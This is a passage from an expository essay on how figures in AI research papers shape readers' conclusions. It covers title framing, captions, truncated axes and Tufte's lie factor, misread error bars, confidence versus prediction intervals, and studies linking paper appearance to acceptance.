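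Recent work has added to this literature but settled little. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of text in data graphics, counts 23 papers that report their own experiments, most of them about comprehension and memory. In the closest recent follow-up, *How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?* (2026), Lim, Pandey and colleagues showed 42 people 50 line graphs from the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* for up to 15 seconds each and asked which of seven patterns they saw. Over half of the participants chose the intended pattern for nine of the ten graphs with titles of 11 words or more, a higher proportion than for graphs with shorter titles. Over half also chose it for seven of 11 graphs with a very obvious shape, despite short or neutral titles.

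This fits the earlier findings, but it is weak evidence that longer titles help. Every graph kept its own title, so any difference between the graphs could look like an effect of the titles. Lim and colleagues also used the title and article to decide which pattern was intended, and only two of the 50 titles named the pattern. A companion paper, *Quick-View Takeaways* (2026), links emotional titles to higher agreement as well, but Lim and colleagues found no consistent difference in agreement between emotional, statistical and neutral titles when they examined the graphs one by one.

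### A caption from a successful application

In 2026, a researcher published their successful December 2025 application to Nanda's MATS stream, along with the project's logbook. The project was about sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of components called latents, each ideally representing one concept. Sometimes a concept that one latent could have represented is split between two, and the applicant wanted to find the training documents that caused this.

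Each point in Figure 1's scatterplot is a pair of latents. One axis shows how similar the two latents' output directions are, and the other shows how strongly their activations correlate across documents. The first sentence of the caption names both quantities. The second points readers to the upper-right quadrant, where pairs are high on both measures, and explains that these pairs are "candidates for split features".

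Without the caption's second sentence, a new reader wouldn't know which part of the plot mattered. But that sentence explains only how to read the plot, not what the applicant found. The caption doesn't give the number of pairs in that quadrant or define "high". It also leaves out the sample, 1,000 documents and 16,384 latents, which appears in the text nearby. One more sentence with the count and the sample would have given readers the result.

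The applicant later regretted not leaving enough time for the write-up and thought the project had been far too complicated. Nanda accepted the application anyway, but he judges more than the writing, so we can't conclude from one acceptance that the captions were the reason. The applicant was glad to have kept the logbook because it made the write-up easier. A logbook is also a good place to write the first sentence of a caption, on the day you first plot the graph.

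## How do figures change what readers conclude?

A figure can affect whether readers understand a result, how large or certain they think it is, and how well they think of the work behind it. Someone can read every number on a graph correctly and still get an exaggerated impression of the difference between them. Researchers have run good experiments on understanding, size and certainty, but the evidence on readers' opinions of the work is mostly correlational.

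### Understanding the result

In a bar chart of averages, the tip of each bar marks the average, so individual values lie on both sides of it. About one reader in five mistook the tip for the highest value in the data, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Sarah Kerns and colleagues, who studied this mistake, call it the bar-tip limit error. A dot with an error bar avoids the problem because it has no filled area that seems to contain the data.

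Rice, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Real-World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics*, tested a representative sample of 3,176 American adults. Each person saw the same data on older people's living arrangements, as a line chart or one of two kinds of stacked bar chart. Participants chose which of five statements the chart supported, then estimated four values from it. Education and age affected how well they did. About 22% rushed through the statements, taking less than five seconds for each, but only 4% rushed the estimates. Rice and colleagues suggest that some people found the statements frustrating, though ticking boxes is also quicker than typing numbers. Readers of AI papers have far more practice with graphs, so these rates probably don't apply to them.

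Practice reading graphs helps less when an axis measures something unfamiliar. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a graph that plots each model's "time horizon" against its release date. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which METR estimates the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

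Many people see hours on the axis of METR's graph and conclude that a model rated at two hours can work alone for that long. METR has explained that the hours instead measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the model might finish the same task in minutes. The tasks also come mostly from software work, so the graph doesn't show that AI can do half of all two-hour jobs. In early 2026, METR warned that its estimates for the strongest models had become very imprecise, because those models could already do nearly all of its tasks. A caption could prevent the main misreading with an example, such as "a two-hour task takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model needs".

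### How large a difference looks

Tufte's lie factor measures how much a graphic exaggerates. It is the size of the effect shown in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data. Suppose two models score 82 and 86, and a bar chart shows their scores on an axis that starts at 80. The bars are 2 and 6 units tall, so the second bar is 200% taller than the first, but the second score is only 4.9% higher. The lie factor is 200/4.9, or about 41.

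For two bars, the calculation simplifies to

lie factor = *v* / (*v* − *b*),

where *v* is the value from which the change starts and *b* is the value at which the axis starts. Here that is 82/2. If the axis started at 70, the lie factor would be 82/12, or about 7, and an axis that started at zero would give exactly 1. Fox News once showed an American tax rate rising from about 35% to about 40% on an axis that started at 34%, which works out at a lie factor of about 35.

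Bar charts with shortened axes make differences look larger, even to people who know about the effect. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies of these charts, in which 83.5% of participants judged the differences to be larger, and the effect persisted after people were taught about it. People who were better at reading graphs were no less susceptible. PhD students were also misled, although without a warning, those in quantitative fields resisted slightly better than those in the humanities. An author who can't fix the axis therefore shouldn't expect a note in the caption to undo the exaggeration.

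Most guides are less strict about starting line graphs at zero. A bar shows a value by its length, so cutting off the bottom changes the proportions, whereas a line shows values by position and slope. Tufte recommends that graphs of change over time use a baseline that shows the data, whether or not it is zero. *Better Figures*, a chapter from a biostatistics course, tells students to worry less about zero when they plot points.

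Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (*Truncating the Y-Axis*, 2019) tested whether a truncated y-axis misleads readers less in line charts than in bar charts. They showed 40 people online a series of bar and line charts whose y-axes started at 0, 25% or 50%, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Starting the axis at 25% raised the average rating by 0.36 points. They found no significant difference between bars and lines, though with 40 people they could have missed a small one.

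In two further experiments, with 32 and 25 people, Correll and colleagues marked the shortened axis with a visible break or made the bars fade out at the bottom. Neither design reliably reduced the exaggeration. In the second experiment, participants also had to type in the values of the first and last bars. Their answers implied about the right difference wherever the axis started, but they still rated the change as more severe when the axis was shortened.

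A line graph can exaggerate as much as a bar chart. The better reason for treating the two differently is that readers of line graphs often need to see a change for which zero is irrelevant. As Correll and colleagues (2020) point out in a blog post about the study, a body temperature of 37°C is normal and 38°C is a fever, but the two would look almost identical on a graph that started at zero. The reader's task matters for bars as well. Long and Kay (2024) found that shortened axes didn't harm people's judgments of the difference between two bars, but some kinds of shortening harmed their judgments of relative growth.

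AI researchers often have trouble choosing where a bar chart's axis should start when scores are near 100%. If accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, bars that start at zero look almost the same, while bars that start at 97% make the second model look twice as good. Researchers can instead plot the error rate, which falls from 2% to 1%, so that the axis starts at zero and the graph still shows that errors halved. On a test of 200 questions, however, the model made only two fewer errors, so the graph needs error bars to show how uncertain the improvement is.

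A graph can also mislead when its bars and labels don't match. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a chart of how often its models behaved deceptively. For coding tasks, the labels gave rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for the older model o3, but GPT-5 had the shorter bar. OpenAI's written announcement gave the correct figure for GPT-5, which was 16.5%. People who looked only at the bars correctly concluded that GPT-5 was less deceptive, while people who read the labels concluded the opposite. In another chart from the launch, the bar for a coding score of 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%.

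Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant the chart to deceive anyone, and the wrong label made its own model look worse. Bars and labels can't disagree like this if software draws both from the same table of results. Anyone who then edits the chart by hand should recheck every label against its bar.

### How certain a result looks

Even researchers often misread error bars. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (Belia et al., 2005) reports an online study of researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals. They saw two averages with error bars and adjusted the figure until they thought the gap was just statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 5% of the time. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about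 how error bars relate to significance. They didn't adequately distinguish 95% confidence intervals from standard errors, and they overlooked the importance of whether the two averages came from separate groups.

Checking whether error bars overlap is a common but unreliable way to judge whether two results differ. When two separate samples have equal standard errors, the difference between their averages is significant at the 5% level once it reaches about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 × √2). Their 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.9 standard errors, so they can overlap a fair amount even when the difference is significant. Standard-error bars stop overlapping at 2, which can leave a clear space between them when the difference isn't significant.

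The flattery experiment would have this problem if the team doubled its samples to 400 questions per condition and got the same shares. The system prompt's 95% interval would run from 20.8% to 29.2%, and the steering vector's from 14.2% to 21.8%. The error bars would still overlap, so many readers would conclude that the experiment hadn't shown a difference between the methods. But the 95% interval for the difference would run from 1.3 to 12.7 percentage points, which excludes zero. The bracket suggested earlier would show the difference and its interval on the graph, so readers wouldn't have to guess from the overlap.

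Readers can also interpret an interval correctly but apply it to the wrong question. A confidence interval around an average doesn't show how much individual outcomes vary, because more data will shrink the interval without reducing that variation.

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested this with an invented game in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. They recruited 2,400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 1,743 after excluding repeat participants and people who failed an attention check. Each player would win 250 Ice Dollars for sliding a boulder farther than an equally skilled opponent, and could rent a special boulder first. The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the special one 104, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for both.

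Some people saw 95% confidence intervals, calculated from 1,000 slides of each boulder. These extended about one metre either side of the averages, so the boulders looked completely different. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover the range of individual slides. These extended 30 metres either side and overlapped almost entirely. The special boulder would win only 57% of the time, making it worth about 18 Ice Dollars to a player who cares only about average winnings. People who saw confidence intervals offered more for it and gave it a higher chance of winning than people who saw prediction intervals.

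The axis range again caused part of this. The graph with confidence intervals covered only 99 to 105 metres, while the other covered 70 to 130. When Hofman and colleagues drew the confidence intervals on the wider axis in a second experiment, people's errors shrank. Prediction intervals still worked better, as did animations that showed one random slide at a time.

Experts also tend to overestimate effects when a figure shows only the uncertainty in the average. Zhang, Heck and colleagues found this in three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty, reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*. Showing the spread of individual outcomes as well made participants' judgments more accurate.

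Even when a graph shows the spread, readers may look mainly at the distance between the averages. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four ways of showing uncertainty with Mechanical Turk workers, each with and without the average marked. Marking the average slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. The bias seems too small to justify leaving averages out of a research graph.

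The boulder problem mostly doesn't affect the flattery graph, because each answer is either flattering or not. Readers can already tell from a share of 18% that roughly one answer in six will flatter the user. If the team instead rated every answer from 1 to 10, two averages with tiny intervals could hide almost complete overlap between the ratings in the two conditions. The team would then need to plot the individual ratings, or their spread, beside the averages.

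### How good the work looks

Reviewers sometimes judge a paper by its appearance. In *Let's keep this guide simple*, a guide for students at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Muratore describes skimming a paper's abstract, figures and equations, and perhaps its conclusion. If those look careless, he writes, "I instantly judge you". He says he has no time to read every paper, so he rules some out early. He is only one reader, but his account describes a plausible way bad figures could hurt a paper.

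In *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Huang (2018) tried to predict acceptance from appearance alone. He shrank each computer-vision paper's pages into one small image and trained a neural network to separate good papers from bad ones. It classified 92% of papers from a 2018 conference correctly. On one setting, it rejected half of the bad papers and only 0.4% of the good ones. A half-empty final page or the lack of an illustrative figure on the first page seemed to make the network more likely to reject a paper.

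Those numbers are less impressive than they sound. The test set had 978 conference papers and 247 workshop papers, so a program that labeled every paper good would have scored 80%. Huang also had no access to rejected papers and used workshop papers instead, some of which had never been submitted to the main conference. The network may therefore have learned to recognize workshop papers rather than bad ones. When Huang left the page headers in, it reached 100% accuracy by relying on them.

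In *Viziometrics* (2016), Poshen Lee, Jevin West and Bill Howe sorted more than eight million figures from biomedical papers by type. They found that papers with higher citation impact tended to have more diagrams and, to a lesser extent, more plots and photographs. They didn't measure the quality of the figures.

In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) repeated Huang's idea with much better data. They removed authors' names and other giveaways from papers, then had models predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted them. Half of the test papers were accepted, so guessing would score 50%. On papers from the conference ICLR, a model given images of the pages was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% for a model given only the text. On a second set of papers, the scores were 77.5% and 74.2%.

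The images therefore added two or three points. Unlike the text version, they included the figures, so the gain may come from the evidence in the graphs and not from how well the graphs were drawn. To look into this, Konan and colleagues squeezed ten pages into a single image. Software could then recover only about 30% of the text, down from 80%, yet accuracy fell by just 2.2 points. This suggests that overall appearance carries some information, but they acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of the text that was still legible.

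None of these studies shows that better figures cause acceptance. A team with more time, money and experienced co-authors will probably produce both stronger results and tidier graphs. Strong results are also easier to graph clearly, because large effects stand out. The decision can also affect the paper, since many of the accepted papers in *PaperScorer*'s second set were versions that authors uploaded after review, and the ICLR papers could include changes made in response to reviewers.

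To measure the effect of figures, someone would have to give randomly chosen reviewers the same paper with either good or poor graphs and compare their scores. Even then the effect might be hard to detect, because reviewers disagree so much. When the conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### Can a polished graph sell a weak result?

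The experiments on axes and intervals support this worry. An author can make a small effect look large without printing any false numbers, and most readers won't correct for it. If reviewers such as Muratore also reward tidy figures, advice to spend a quarter of the writing time on figures could help weak work pass review.

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda advises authors to "inform, not persuade". He thinks overclaiming may bring authors more hype but loses them the respect of the researchers who matter. When he reads a bold claim, he assumes it is false and looks for holes, and if he finds one the authors haven't checked, he generally moves on. Readers like him give authors a reason to be honest, but that reason is weaker when readers only skim, and Nanda concedes that researchers have real career incentives to get published.

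His practical safeguards are more useful because they change what goes into the graph. He wants authors to compare their method with the strongest baseline they can build, and warns that people naturally put more effort into their own new technique. If the flattery team spent six weeks on its steering vector and ten minutes on the system prompt, the seven-point gap might only reflect the difference in effort. The team should try many prompts, use a separate set of questions to choose the best one, and report how many it tried.

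Nanda recommends that authors include some randomly chosen examples of a model's output and say how selectively they picked the rest. Three striking replies in a figure may be the best three of 200. He also considers a paper substantially weaker if it doesn't acknowledge its key limitations. These safeguards depend on the author's honesty, since readers can't tell from a figure whether the examples were random. Publishing the code and the full set of outputs lets them check.

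None of this would catch a shortened axis, so an author should also work out the lie factor of any bar chart that doesn't start at zero. A clear graph also can't make up for weak evidence. Nanda advises against treating *p* < 0.05 as good enough, and cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. Findings with *p* at or below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05. Machine learning may differ, but the flattery team's imagined result with 400 questions per condition has a *p* of about 0.016, which falls in the weaker range. The team should repeat the experiment before it puts "steering beats prompting" above the graph.
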